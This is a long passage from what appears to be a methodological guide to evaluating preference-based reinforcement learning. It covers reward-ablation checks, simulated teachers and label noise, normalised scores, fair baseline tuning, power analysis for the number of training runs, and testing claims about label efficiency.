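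Most of the Half-Cheetah data doesn't have this bias, since every episode there lasts 1,000 steps. Agents trained on that data with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation, though imitation is enough to do well on expert data. The true reward also generally helped when the Hopper or Walker2d data came from many different policies, because an agent then has many ways to stay within the data and only some of them are good. A large, varied dataset is therefore usually a better test of reward learning than a small set of good demonstrations.

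The check should change only the reward. When Li and colleagues trained on wrong rewards, they also removed the recorded steps on which the robot fell. For an algorithm called CQL on medium Walker2d data, this removal caused nearly all of the drop in episode length. Episodes lasted 991 steps with the true reward and the full data, 130 with the true reward and those steps removed, and 105 with a zero reward and those steps removed. The drop from 991 to 105 is therefore not strong evidence that CQL needs the reward. With another algorithm, ATAC, episode length barely changed in either case. Since a dataset can pass the check with one algorithm and fail with another, researchers should run it with the algorithm they plan to use.

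### Datasets that pass, and tasks that are still too easy or too hard

Choi and colleagues collected new datasets for this purpose. For eight robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, they saved the experience of SAC agents during training and stopped when about half the attempts succeeded. They then ran the check with the offline algorithm IQL, using zero, random and negative rewards. The table shows success rates in per cent for five of the tasks, averaged over six runs. It also includes two preference-based methods with 500 labels. The standard method learns a reward from separate pairs of clips, using the Bradley-Terry formula, while LiRE, the new method, sorts clips into ranked lists and derives many pairs from each list.

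| Task | True reward | Zero reward | Standard method | LiRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a box | 93.4 | 0.5 | 10.3 | 51.5 |
| Pull a lever | 98.5 | 1.3 | 50.5 | 95.7 |
| Open a drawer | 100.0 | 25.7 | 98.1 | 99.4 |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 78.8 | 24.7 | 24.8 | 49.1 |
| Press a button behind a wall | 56.3 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 79.1 |

All five tasks clearly pass, and so do the other three. On the sweeping task, comparing with zero reward also shows that the standard method got nothing useful from its 500 labels, which its 25% success rate alone would not reveal.

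A task that passes can still be too easy. The drawer task needs a reward, but with 500 labels both methods score so close to 100% that it could hardly distinguish them. A task can also be too hard to distinguish the methods, if both are stuck near the zero-reward score. A sensible procedure is to run the older method at the planned label budget and keep tasks on which its score leaves room for improvement. Researchers should do this before they run the new method, since otherwise they may be tempted to keep the tasks on which it wins.

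Small details of a dataset can decide whether it tests reward learning. Li and colleagues also used Meta-World, but they marked the end of an episode when the arm reached its goal. Some algorithms trained on this data with wrong rewards then did about as well as imitation, or better. They note that the original environment, where successes and failures all last 500 steps, generally lacks the bias that helped those algorithms. The name of a benchmark is therefore not enough to show that a comparison tests reward learning.

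Online methods such as PEBBLE are less exposed to this problem, because their agents explore and can follow a wrong reward into new situations. The check is still worth running on them, because earlier work cited by Shin and colleagues found that a reward of +1 or −1 at every step was often enough to imitate agents on standard RL tasks. For PEBBLE, a zero-reward run would also show how much of the score comes from its exploration phase, which uses no labels.

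### Simulated teachers and what they leave out

Most comparisons use simulated teachers, because human labels are slow to collect. Lee and colleagues built B-Pref around six such teachers and four tasks. In two of the tasks a two-legged or four-legged robot learns to walk, and in the other two a robot arm presses a button or sweeps an object into a hole. All six teachers come from one program, which chooses between clips with the Bradley-Terry formula. In place of each clip's total reward it uses a weighted total, where r_t is the true reward at step t and H is the number of steps:

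$$\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r_t$$

β sets how consistently the teacher picks the better clip, and γ sets how much the teacher discounts the early part of a clip. The teacher then flips its answer with probability ε.

| Teacher | What it does | Changed setting |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with more true reward | None (β infinite, γ = 1, ε = 0) |
| Stoc | Chooses at random, with the probability above | β = 1 |
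| Mistake | Gives the oracle's answer, but flips 10% of answers | ε = 0.1 |
| Skip | Declines to answer if both clips earn too little reward | Skip threshold above 0 |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the clips earn similar rewards | Tie threshold above 0 |
| Myopic | Pays more attention to the end of a clip | γ = 0.9 |

The appendix gives ε as 0 for the Mistake teacher, which must be a slip, since that would make it an oracle.

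The Skip and Equal thresholds rise as the agent improves, because each is 10% of the average reward that the current policy earns over the length of a clip. If the policy earns 600 points in a 1,000-step episode, it earns an average of 30 points in a 50-step clip, so the threshold is 3 points. The Myopic teacher puts about 65% of its weight on the last ten steps of a 50-step clip (own calculations).

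The same value of β can produce teachers of very different reliability. The walking tasks give at most 1 point per step and use clips of 50 steps, so two clips that differ by 1% of the maximum differ by 0.5 points, and the Stoc teacher picks the better one 62% of the time. The arm tasks give up to 10 points per step and use clips of 25 steps, so a 1% difference is 2.5 points, and the Stoc teacher picks the better clip 92% of the time (own calculations). A paper that reports "β = 1" should also report the share of wrong answers on each task.

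Lee and colleagues ran each combination ten times and reported the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores, with 95% intervals. PEBBLE had between 500 and 2,000 labels on the walking tasks and 10,000 or 20,000 on the arm tasks. Results with the oracle did not predict results with the other teachers. On the four-legged robot, PEBBLE and PrefPPO sometimes did better with Skip or Equal than with the oracle, presumably because a forced choice between two nearly equal clips trains the reward model on a distinction that does not matter.

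B-Pref changes its oracle, a simulated teacher, one flaw at a time, so researchers can see what each flaw does. Real people combine several flaws, and they judge from video, whereas the simulated teacher reads exact rewards. A deeper limitation is that the simulated teacher judges behavior by exactly what the final score measures. People may want something else, as they did when they preferred an Ant robot that stayed upright.

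A small study by Shin and colleagues suggests that simulated labels can be adequate for simple goals. Six people gave labels to teach an agent a goal position in the medium-sized maze. The best version scored 122.6, which is 87% of the way from the random policy's score to the score with the true reward (own calculation). The same query rule reached 86% with simulated labels. But anyone can see whether a dot is moving towards a goal, so this is little evidence that simulated labels can stand in for people's judgements of a robot's gait.

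### Mistakes that depend on the clips

The Mistake teacher is as likely to err when comparing a walk with a fall as when comparing two nearly identical walks. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, made the probability of a mistake depend on the clips. Some of their teachers err on clips that look alike, others on clips that differ in how hard the robot's joints push, and "Margin" teachers on the pairs about which the reward model is least certain. The Stoc teacher already errs more often when two clips earn similar rewards, but such clips may not look alike.

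The tests of these teachers mainly used RIME, a method that filters out labels that conflict strongly with the reward model's predictions. With 30% wrong labels on Half-Cheetah, RIME's average score over five runs was 473 with evenly spread mistakes and 182 with margin mistakes, and the 95% interval for the difference is 144 to 439. Mistakes on similar clips are harder to detect, but they also distort the reward less, so they can do less harm than evenly spread ones. With 40% wrong labels on the two-legged walker, RIME scored 360 with mistakes on clips that were close together and 120 with evenly spread mistakes, and the interval for the difference is about 30 to 450 (own calculations).

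Other differences in the study are less certain. With 10% wrong labels on the four-legged robot, the score was 575 points with evenly spread mistakes and 326 with a mixture of similarity and margin mistakes, but the interval for the difference runs from −95 to 593 (own calculation). Li, Kethireddy and Das also report that RIME was often not the best of four methods, although the other three have no filter for mistakes. It failed to come first in 94% of cases on Half-Cheetah, 63% on the walker and 56% on the four-legged robot. If the four methods were equally good, each would fail to come first 75% of the time, so only the Half-Cheetah figure suggests RIME is worse than its rivals.

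They did not study human mistakes, but they used vision-language models as teachers. The smallest model gave the wrong answer for 46% of pairs in a pole-balancing task, mostly when the two images were similar. The agent trained on its labels still learned to balance the pole fairly well, with a return of −201. When mistakes were evenly spread at the same rate, the return was −2,237. The percentage of wrong labels is therefore a poor description of a teacher. To test a claim that one method tolerates mistakes, researchers should run every method with at least one teacher whose mistakes are evenly spread and one whose mistakes depend on the clips.

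### Dividing by the score of a true-reward agent

A return of 600 may be excellent on one task and poor on another. Lee and colleagues therefore divide the average return of a preference-based method by the average return of RL on the true reward, and call the result the normalised return. A normalised return of 0.75 means that the method's average return was three-quarters that of an agent trained on the true reward. On the arm tasks, they report success rates instead.

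The agents in the denominator have training noise too. Suppose ten runs of a new method average 600, ten runs with the true reward average 800, and the standard deviation is 100 in both groups. Each average has a standard error of 31.6. If a researcher treats 800 as exact, the ratio of 0.75 has a standard error of 0.040. To include the uncertainty of the denominator, divide each standard error by its own average, square the two results, add them, take the square root and multiply by the ratio:

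$$0.75 \times \sqrt{\left(\frac{31.6}{600}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{31.6}{800}\right)^2} \approx 0.049$$

With only three true-reward runs, the standard error would be 0.067 (own calculations). Error bars that omit this uncertainty make a claim such as "reaches 75% of true-reward performance" look more precise than it is.

When researchers divide scores by the true-reward agents' average and then average the results over tasks, noise in the denominator can change which of two methods is ahead. Within a single task it cannot, as long as both methods' scores are divided by the same number. In an invented example, method A scores 400 on one task and 500 on another, while method B scores 500 and 410. If the true-reward agents average 500 on both tasks, B is ahead by 0.91 to 0.90. If one of five true-reward runs fails completely on the second task, the average there drops to 400, and A is ahead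 by 1.03 to 1.01, even though neither method's raw scores have changed.

The choice of denominator can also reverse a ranking on a single task. Suppose one method uses SAC and scores 600, while SAC with the true reward scores 800. Another uses PPO and scores 450, while PPO with the true reward scores 500. Dividing each method's score by its own algorithm's score with the true reward gives 0.75 and 0.90, which ranks the method with the lower return first. These ratios are a reasonable measure of how much each method loses by learning from preferences, but they mislead readers who want to know which method works better, so papers should also report the raw returns.

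Ratios also need a meaningful zero. AWR's true-reward score on random Half-Cheetah data is 11, so a method that reached 33 would have a normalised return of 3.0. On the scale that starts from the random policy's score of −286, the same method would get only 1.07 (own calculation). On either scale, a method can outscore training on the true reward, as LiRE's result on the button behind a wall shows.

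### Giving the older method a fair chance

Most algorithms have settings that researchers must choose, such as the learning rate. Equal tuning means both methods get the same number of candidate settings, the same number of trial runs and the same rule for choosing the best setting. Equal tuning applies to language-model methods too.

Suppose two methods both score 60 on average with their default settings and 66 with the best of four learning rates. A researcher who tunes only the new method will find a gain of about 6 points, however many runs the experiment has, but the gain disappears if the researcher tunes both.

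Choosing settings on the same runs that are later reported produces an apparent gain even when the settings do not matter. Suppose the new method scores 60 on average with any of four learning rates, with a standard deviation of 10. The researcher trains it five times with each rate and reports the best group of five. That group will average 64.6, while five runs of the older method with a single setting will average 60. A test at the usual 5% level would wrongly favor the new method about 8% of the time, instead of the intended 2.5% (own calculations, treating the standard deviation as known). Researchers can avoid this by picking the setting first and then training again with new seeds.

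A setting can score much higher in tuning than on new seeds. Li and colleagues compared up to four settings on D4RL with two seeds each, then ran the best one on ten new seeds. In one case, an algorithm trained on random rewards averaged 101.1 on the tuning runs but 58.8 on the new ones. They suspect that two seeds were too few for tuning. Because they reported only the new runs, the 101.1 did not enter their comparison.

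They also picked the settings by the true score, even for agents trained on wrong rewards, so some information about the true reward reached agents that were supposed to have none. Preference-based methods tuned on the hidden reward likewise benefit from information that nobody has in real use. Tuning also uses labels. Testing four settings twice, with 500 labels per run, takes 4,000 labels, eight times the budget that the paper would report. The comparison is still fair if both methods are tuned this way, but the scores are likely to be better than a user would get.

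A fair baseline should also include every part of the new method except the idea under test. LiRE differs from the standard method by using ranked lists and by replacing the exponentials in the Bradley-Terry formula with the summed rewards. On the sweeping task, LiRE scored 49.1 and the standard method 24.8. When Choi and colleagues gave the standard method the new formula but not the lists, it scored 49.7, so the lists contributed nothing there. On the box task, the new formula alone raised the standard method's score only from 10.3 to 11.3, while LiRE scored 51.5, which is good evidence that the lists help on that task.

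Training length also affects the size of the difference. In the main comparison, both reward models were trained for 300 passes over the labels. With 5,000 passes, the standard method rose from 0.1 to 25.4 on the button behind a wall, while LiRE stayed at about 78. LiRE's advantage on this task is real, but about a third of its lead in the main comparison came from stopping the standard method early (own calculation). The paper also reports two scores for Shin and colleagues' method on the lever task, 54.7 in the main comparison and 96.0 in a later one, apparently with the same formula and number of labels. LiRE scored 95.7, so it has an advantage there only against the lower score.

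Running every method in the same code removes many such differences. Choi and colleagues did this for the methods that learn a separate reward model, all of which use the same version of IQL. For two methods without a reward model, they used the original code with its supplied settings. This is a reasonable way to avoid reimplementation mistakes, but it weakens those two comparisons because the supplied settings may not suit the new datasets. Pre-training should also match across methods. In B-Pref, even the agents with the true reward had the same kind of pre-training as PEBBLE and PrefPPO, so pre-training didn't give any of them an advantage.

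Finally, researchers should decide before training how to score each run, since the audits showed how much reporting the best evaluation can inflate the result. Choi and colleagues tested each policy on 50 episodes after every 5,000 training steps and averaged the last five tests. Under this rule, LiRE scored 77.5 on an object-sweeping task, compared with 94.1 for Shin and colleagues' method. Choi and colleagues say that LiRE's best policy during training was competitive, but their main results report 77.5.

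## Choosing the number of training runs

Once researchers have chosen the tasks, teacher, baselines and scoring rule, they can use power analysis to calculate, before training begins, how many runs they need for a good chance of detecting a difference of a chosen size. Most researchers seem to use a customary number instead. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the deep RL papers at a large 2022 conference. Of the 18 that used a standard set of simulated-robot tasks, 11 had three to five runs and only three had more than ten.

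### The calculation

A power analysis has four steps:

1. Fix the smallest difference worth detecting, Δ. This is the smallest gain that would change what somebody does, such as switching to a method that takes twice the computing time. A claim about label savings has to be converted into a difference in score first.
2. Estimate σ, the standard deviation between runs of the same method.
3. Set the error rates. The usual choice is 5% false positives with a two-sided test, which can declare either method the winner, and 80% power.
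4. Compute n, the number of runs per method.

The formula for step 4 follows from the standard error. With n runs per method, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). The test declares a winner if the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Observed differences scatter around the true one in a bell curve, and 80% of a bell curve lies above a point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. To get 80% power, that point must fall on the threshold, so the true difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting Δ = 2.80 × σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

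$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{\rm significance} + z_{\rm power})^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

where the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84. If the methods have different standard deviations, the sum of their squares replaces 2σ². For 90% power the factor is 21.0 instead of 15.7.

The imaginary methods A and B had a standard deviation of 10, so detecting a true difference of 10 points takes 16 runs each, not five. Detecting a difference of 5 points takes 63 runs each, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed (own calculations).

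The formula treats σ as known, but a t-test estimates it from the same runs, which slightly lowers the test's power. The table compares the formula with an exact calculation for the t-test. It also gives the power that Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019) found in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* by simulating thousands of Welch's t-tests on bell-shaped scores.

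| True difference | Runs per method, formula | Runs per method, t-test | Power with 5 runs | Power with 10 runs | Power with 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 63 | 64 | 9% | 19% | 34% |
| 1 standard deviation | 16 | 17 | 27% | 55% | 86% |
| 2 standard deviations | 4 | 6 | 77% | 99% | Over 99% |

We calculated the two columns of run counts and the last entry ourselves. The formula is accurate enough for planning, but if it gives fewer than about ten runs, it is sensible to add two more.

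### What the formula implies for language models

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applies the same formula to language models trained by RL with rewards from programs that check answers, not from human preferences. Accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.05, or 5 percentage points. A gain of 5 points then needs 15.7 × (5/5)², or 16, runs per method. A gain of 3 points needs 15.7 × (5/3)², or 44, and a gain of 2 points needs 15.7 × (5/2)², or 99. Verma concludes that most small gains reported from one or three runs have too few runs to support them by this calculation. In a caption in the same chapter, Verma calls a 5-point gain defensible with three runs. That can't be right, because Welch's test would detect a gain of that size only about 12% of the time in the simulations by Colas and colleagues.

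Verma also warns that the standard deviation in the formula must describe the spread between independent training runs. If one model answers half of 500 questions correctly, the sampling error of its score is 2.2 points. A researcher who used 2.2 instead of 5 would conclude that four runs are enough to detect a 5-point gain, when the experiment needs 16 (own calculation). The variation between checkpoints of one run doesn't belong in the formula either.

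A similar spread appears in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model. Two baseline runs with different seeds averaged 76.2% and 68.7%, a gap of 7.5 points, while the largest effect in the study was 6.3 points. With a standard deviation of about 4.4 points, detecting that effect with 90% power would take about 11 runs per method, and detecting a 3.2-point effect would take about 40.

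Scoring each run as a success or a failure increases the number of runs needed. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares two kinds of agent by the share of runs that learn a task. Detecting a 10-point difference in that share takes 93 runs per agent, and a 5-point difference takes 369. The paper's three-run pilot could have supported only a claim of a gap of about 20 points or more. Final success rates were much easier to measure reliably. A pass mark discards information about how well each run did, so researchers should normally compare the scores themselves.

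The figures of 93 and 369 assume a paired comparison, in which the agents in each pair share a seed and the test uses the difference between their scores. Pairing reduces the number of runs needed if the paired scores are positively correlated. A correlation of 0.5 halves the number, and a correlation of zero leaves it unchanged (own calculation). Bjorck and colleagues found almost no correlation between RL agents that shared initial weights and first experience, so sharing a seed probably helps little for such agents. Giving both methods the same freshly drawn set of labels in each pair may help more, especially if the label budget is small.

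### A worked example

Colas and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on Half-Cheetah with two versions of DDPG, one that explores by adding noise to its actions and one that adds noise to its network's weights. A pilot of five runs each gave averages of 3,523 and 4,905, a difference of 1,382 points, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. Welch's t-test found no significant difference (p = 0.1). They then calculated that such a test would miss a true difference of 1,382 points 51% of the time with five runs and 19% of the time with ten, so they chose ten.

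With five runs, the standard error of the difference is √((1,341² + 990²)/5), or 745, so a true difference of 1,382 is 1.85 standard errors. That is almost exactly the threshold of 1.88 for a one-sided test, which checks only whether the second version is better. Such a test would therefore miss the difference about half the time, which matches the published 51%. A two-sided test has a threshold of 2.34 and would miss the difference about two-thirds of the time. With ten runs, the two-sided test would still miss it 31% of the time, and getting below 20% takes 13 runs (own calculations). The paper appears to mix the two kinds of test, since the pilot's p-value of 0.1 fits a two-sided one.

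A one-sided test is legitimate if the researchers choose it beforehand and would treat a win for the other method the same as finding no difference. But it doubles the chance of wrongly declaring the new method better, from 2.5% with a two-sided test to 5%. Researchers should report which test they planned for and use the same one to analyse the results.

The ten-run experiment gave averages of 3,690 and 5,323, a significant difference with a published p-value of 0.0037. The published averages and standard deviations give p-values of about 0.006 for a one-sided test and 0.011 for a two-sided test (own calculation), so the difference is still significant.

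But planning for the difference observed in the pilot is risky, because its 95% interval ran from about −360 to 3,130 points. If the true difference had been half the observed one, the experiment would have needed about 46 runs per version (own calculations). Researchers should use a pilot to estimate the standard deviation and choose Δ by judging which gains matter.

### Why small pilots mislead

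Five runs also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. In the pilot just described, the first version of DDPG had a higher standard deviation than the other (1,341 against 990), but with ten runs it had a lower one (1,086 against 1,454).

Colas and colleagues calculated how such errors affect the planned number of runs. If the true difference is 0.9 standard deviations, detecting it 80% of the time takes 17 runs per method by their calculation. If five-run pilots underestimate both standard deviations by 40%, the same calculation gives seven runs, which would detect the difference a little less than half the time. These numbers again assume a one-sided test. The two-sided equivalents are 21 and nine runs (own calculations).

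If scores follow a bell curve, an error of 40% occurs in about 16% of single five-run pilots and in about 6% of combined estimates from two such pilots (own calculation). Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and then more runs than the formula gives. In this example, a pilot of that size would be larger than the experiment it was meant to plan. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests about ten pilot runs.

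A less demanding precaution is to plan with a pessimistic standard deviation. After a pilot of ten runs, the true standard deviation exceeds 1.3 times the estimate only about 20% of the time. Planning with this larger value multiplies the required number of runs by 1.7. After a pilot of five runs, the same protection requires multiplying the estimate by 1.56 and the number of runs by 2.4 (own calculations).

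Neither precaution helps with rare failures that the pilot doesn't contain. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent, trained with the DQN algorithm on a simple navigation task, that failed badly in about 5% of runs. A pilot of ten runs has a 60% chance of including no such failure, in which case it overstates the average and understates the spread. Suppose successful runs score 80 with a standard deviation of 5, and one run in 20 scores zero. To detect a difference of 10 points, the formula gives four runs if the pilot contains no failures, but 52 with the true standard deviation of 18 (own calculation). According to the same guide, five runs are almost never enough for strong claims, and even 30 can be too few when scores are very skewed.

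Researchers can use large published studies in place of a pilot or to check one. Tanaka and Mahmood's average standard deviations were 8.5% of the score range for SAC and 13.3% for PPO. Detecting a 10-point difference would take 12 runs per method at SAC's standard deviation and 28 at PPO's, and detecting a 5-point difference would take 46 and 112 (own calculations). Preference-based methods may be noisier, so researchers should revise these starting values once they have several runs of the older method on their own task.

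### How quickly intervals narrow

The benchmark *CRAX* directly measured how extra training runs affect the precision of an average score. Its developers trained eight algorithms 20 times on each of eight simulated tasks, 1,280 runs in all (own calculation). They measured how far the 95% confidence interval extended on each side of the average, as a percentage of that average.

| Runs | Distance from average to end of interval |
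|---|---|
| 2 | About 90% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 20, hardest tasks only | About 30% |

The first three rows average over all the tasks. On the hardest tasks, the interval stays wide even with 20 runs because agents occasionally fail to learn anything useful. On the easiest tasks, such as steering a ball to a series of goals, the interval is about 5% with only 10 runs.

Three runs gave a narrower interval than 20 runs on two tasks: Reacher Reach, where a two-jointed arm has to touch a target, and Point Push, where an agent pushes a block to a goal. On each task the three scores agreed by luck, and the researchers could not have known this from those scores alone.

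The developers conclude that each run beyond the fifth adds little on most tasks, and they use ten in their main results. That conclusion is reasonable for describing how well one algorithm performs, but it doesn't show that five runs are enough to compare two. If two methods each have an interval of ±22%, the interval for their difference is about ±26% of the average score, so a smaller gap would not be significant. Detecting a 10% gap with this spread would take about 50 runs per method (own calculations).

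Fifty runs are practical on a benchmark like this one because the simulation runs on a graphics processor. One PPO run on Reacher Reach takes 13 minutes, so 100 runs would take about 22 hours on a single processor (own calculation). A preference-based version would take longer because it also trains a reward model, but a simulated teacher answers almost instantly.

### The case against ranking by benchmark

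Some researchers conclude that benchmarks can't support most rankings. In *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) tested eight standard RL algorithms on 14 classic, mostly small tasks. They ran each algorithm on each task about 334,000 times, or some 37 million runs in total (own calculation), and treated the results as the truth. They then simulated 1,000 smaller studies at each of several sizes by drawing at random from these runs.

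In Jordan and colleagues' evaluation, the 95% interval for an algorithm's overall score was still 0.15 wide on average with 100 runs per algorithm and task, on a scale that runs mostly from 0 to 1. Identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of runs per algorithm and task, because no algorithm was best on every task and the top algorithms had similar overall scores. The intervals were computed with the bootstrap, and with few runs they missed the true value too often. The researchers advise against relying on these intervals for general benchmarks with fewer than 100 runs.

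Their standard is stricter than the one most human feedback papers need to meet. They wanted to pick the best of eight algorithms, widened every interval to allow for 112 combinations of algorithm and task, and counted two algorithms as different only if their intervals did not overlap. For two methods, those choices require about four times as many runs as one planned test of the difference (own calculation). When they compared three algorithms whose performance differed clearly, the best one was much easier to identify. The figure of hundreds or thousands of runs therefore applies to full rankings of algorithms that perform similarly, and is weak evidence about how many runs a comparison of PEBBLE with one proposed improvement would need.

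Their more important objection is that a benchmark can show that a method worked but not why. They recommend controlled experiments on how an algorithm works, which they call scientific testing. In a survey of 144 non-theoretical RL papers from a 2022 conference, 91% contained benchmark comparisons and 35% contained such experiments.

As an example, Jordan and colleagues asked whether exploration methods improve an agent's behaviour everywhere or only along its usual route. Some of these methods give the agent a bonus for trying rarely used actions, and others start episodes from rarely visited places. They used a small grid of four rooms, where they could calculate the best possible behaviour from every position, and measured how far each agent's behaviour fell short of it over 100 runs. Starting from rarely visited places improved behaviour over a larger part of the grid, but no method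 came close to the best possible result.

The approach suits human feedback methods well, because many of them come with an explanation that researchers can test. SURF, for example, uses the reward model's confident predictions as labels, on the assumption that they are good enough. With a simulated teacher, researchers can compare thousands of those predictions with the true answers in every run and see whether their accuracy falls as the agent's behaviour changes. This takes far fewer runs than detecting a 3-point gain in the final score, but it still takes several, because all the predictions in one run come from the same reward model. Accurate labels also wouldn't prove that SURF produces better agents, so such an experiment can support a benchmark result but not replace it.

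### Large effects need few runs

When two methods are far apart, a handful of runs is enough, as the last row of the power table shows. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares two ways of training a small language model, with three runs each. The average scores differed by 0.042 to 0.050, while each method's original run was within 0.0015 of the average of its two repeats. The new method's worst run beat the old method's best run on every measure. That order alone would be weak evidence, because if the two methods were equally good, the three runs of one or the other would still take the top three places 10% of the time (own calculation). The result is convincing because the gap between the methods is roughly 30 times those differences between runs.

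Some differences between human feedback methods are probably large enough to detect with only a few runs. On the lever task, LiRE beat the standard method by 45 percentage points. Even if the standard deviation between runs were 20 points, the six runs that Choi and colleagues used would detect a true gap of that size more than 80% of the time (own calculation).

The gap between well-known algorithms is often smaller. Colas and colleagues ran SAC and TD3, an improved version of DDPG, 192 times each on Half-Cheetah, and the average scores differed by 0.93 standard deviations. They say 10 to 15 runs would be enough to detect this difference, but the formula gives 19, and in their simulations ten runs had only 55% power for a slightly larger difference. The real scores were not bell-shaped, which might explain the lower estimate of 10 to 15, but planning for 19 runs is safer.

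Expecting a large effect justifies using five runs only if the researchers are willing to report no difference when a large one doesn't appear. A large gap in five runs doesn't prove that the effect is large, because when one method wins in a small experiment, its measured lead tends to be larger than its true lead.

### When the runs are unaffordable

Sixteen runs of each of two methods, with 700 human labels per run, would take 22,400 labels (own calculation). Reusing one set of 700 labels in every run takes fewer labels, but the spread between runs leaves out the variation from the labels, and the result applies only to that set. A practical compromise is to make the main comparison with simulated teachers and use a few runs with human labels to check that the result is in the same direction.

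Even with simulated teachers, computing power can limit the number of runs. Researchers can then use the formula to calculate and report the smallest difference that their experiment could reliably detect. If the standard deviation is 10 points, an experiment with 80% power can detect a difference of 31 points with three runs per method, 20 with five, 13 with ten and 9 with 20 (own calculations for a two-sided t-test). Finding no significant difference with five runs per method therefore doesn't show that the methods are equally good, because the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 10 or 15 points.

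Another option is to reduce the spread between runs. The number of runs needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so cutting the standard deviation to a third reduces the number needed by eight-ninths. Verma found roughly this reduction when training with a model whose weights were stored as 4-bit numbers, and the runs needed for one claim fell from 56 to about seven. This saving holds only if the difference between the methods stays the same size, and the result would be about 4-bit models.

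Researchers can also reuse old runs. If a public archive holds a very large number of runs of the older method, they need only eight runs of the new method, instead of 16, to detect a difference of one standard deviation (own calculation). The old runs must use the same code, settings, tasks and scoring rule, or the comparison will have the same codebase problems that the audits found.

Researchers who don't know how large the effect is can add runs in stages, but they need a test designed for this. With an ordinary test, checking after every five runs and stopping at the first significant result, up to 25 runs, produces a false winner about 14% of the time instead of 5% (own calculation, treating the standard deviation as known). *AdaStop* uses stricter thresholds to account for the repeated testing, and it handles one task at a time. Mathieu and colleagues used it with batches of five and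 a limit of 30 runs. On Half-Cheetah, it separated SAC from PPO after five runs each. On Hopper, it took ten to separate SAC from DDPG and TRPO, and it had not separated SAC from PPO after 30. They describe SAC and PPO as performing equally there, though an ordinary t-test with 30 runs would often miss a difference smaller than about 0.7 standard deviations (own calculation). With few runs, AdaStop's guarantee also covers only whether two sets of scores follow the same distribution, so a difference in spread, not only in average, could produce a significant result.

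When researchers can afford only one run, Jordan and colleagues suggest choosing a question that can be answered with one. Researchers can save the state of training partway through, change one component, continue briefly and measure the effect, then return to the saved state and try another component. For a preference-based method, they could save an agent after 200 labels, let two query rules each choose the next 50, and compare how well the resulting reward models predict new choices. Repeating this from several points in training would show how the rules behave within that run, but not which rule gives better agents on average. A paper with only such evidence should present the final score as a demonstration that the method can work, not as proof that it beats another.

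## Testing a claim that a method needs fewer labels

Papers that claim label efficiency usually state a factor, such as a quarter of the labels, but the formula for the number of runs needed uses a difference in score. To convert the factor into a score difference, researchers must know how fast the score rises with the label budget, which they also have to estimate from noisy runs.

### A horizontal distance

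The label saving at a given score is the horizontal gap between two methods' curves on a graph of average score against label budget, whereas the vertical gap is the difference in score at a given budget. If method A needs 1,000 labels to reach a score of 0.70 and method B needs 250, the saving at that score is a factor of 4.

People who compare optimization programs face the same choice. The guide *COCO* (2016) calls the vertical comparison fixed-budget and the horizontal one fixed-target. It recommends fixed targets because a ratio of budgets is easy to interpret, whereas a result that is "twice as good" can be a small or large improvement depending on the problem. A companion paper on the software, also titled *COCO* (2016), covers runs that never reach the target. The budget these runs need is undefined, and the data give only a lower limit. If A has not reached 0.70 with 1,000 labels,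 the largest budget tested, and B reaches it with 250, then A needs more than 4 times as many labels as B, but the ratio could be 5 or 500.

The saving can also change with the target accuracy. *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (2021) therefore averages the horizontal distance between the two methods' curves over all the accuracy levels that both reached. It compares two ways of fine-tuning a language model, one of which phrases the task as a text to complete. On a language task called MNLI, this phrasing was worth about 3,500 extra training examples. That figure comes from curves that use the best of four runs at each data size and are adjusted so that they never fall. The appendix repeats the calculation with the mean, which is better for human feedback methods because the best of four runs favours a method whose results vary widely.

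### From a factor to a gap in score

Suppose the score rises by s each time the label budget doubles, and by the same amount for both methods. If B needs f times fewer labels, B with N labels scores as well as A with f × N labels. That is log₂(f) doublings more than N, so the gap between the methods at any one budget is

$$\text{gap} = s \times \log_2 f$$

Suppose scores range from 0 to 1, rise by 0.10 with each doubling of labels, and have a standard deviation of 0.18 between runs. A fourfold saving in labels is two doublings, so the gap in scores is 0.20. The formula for 80% power gives 15.7 × (0.18/0.20)², which rounds up to 13 runs per method. The other rows follow the same steps (own calculations).

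| Label saving | Doublings | Gap in score | Runs per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25-fold | 0.32 | 0.032 | About 490 |
| 1.5-fold | 0.58 | 0.058 | 149 |
| 2-fold | 1 | 0.10 | 51 |
| 4-fold | 2 | 0.20 | 13 |
| 8-fold | 3 | 0.30 | 6 |

A 20% saving in labels (the 1.25-fold row) would interest anyone who pays for them, but almost nobody can afford enough runs to detect it.

These runs are enough to show that B saves some labels, but not how many. To show that the saving exceeds a stated factor, researchers can give A that many times as many labels as B. If B with 250 labels scores significantly higher than A with 500, the saving is more than twofold. When the true saving is fourfold, the gap in this test is only 0.10, because doubling A's labels closes half of the original gap. The test therefore needs 51 runs per method, and with 13 it would detect this gap only about 29% of the time (own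 calculations).

A claim that B with 250 labels matches A with 1,000 needs a different test, because two scores can be far apart without differing significantly. Researchers can choose a margin in advance, such as 0.05, and require the whole 95% interval for B's score minus A's to lie above −0.05. With the same standard deviation, this takes about 200 runs per method if the true scores are equal (own calculation).

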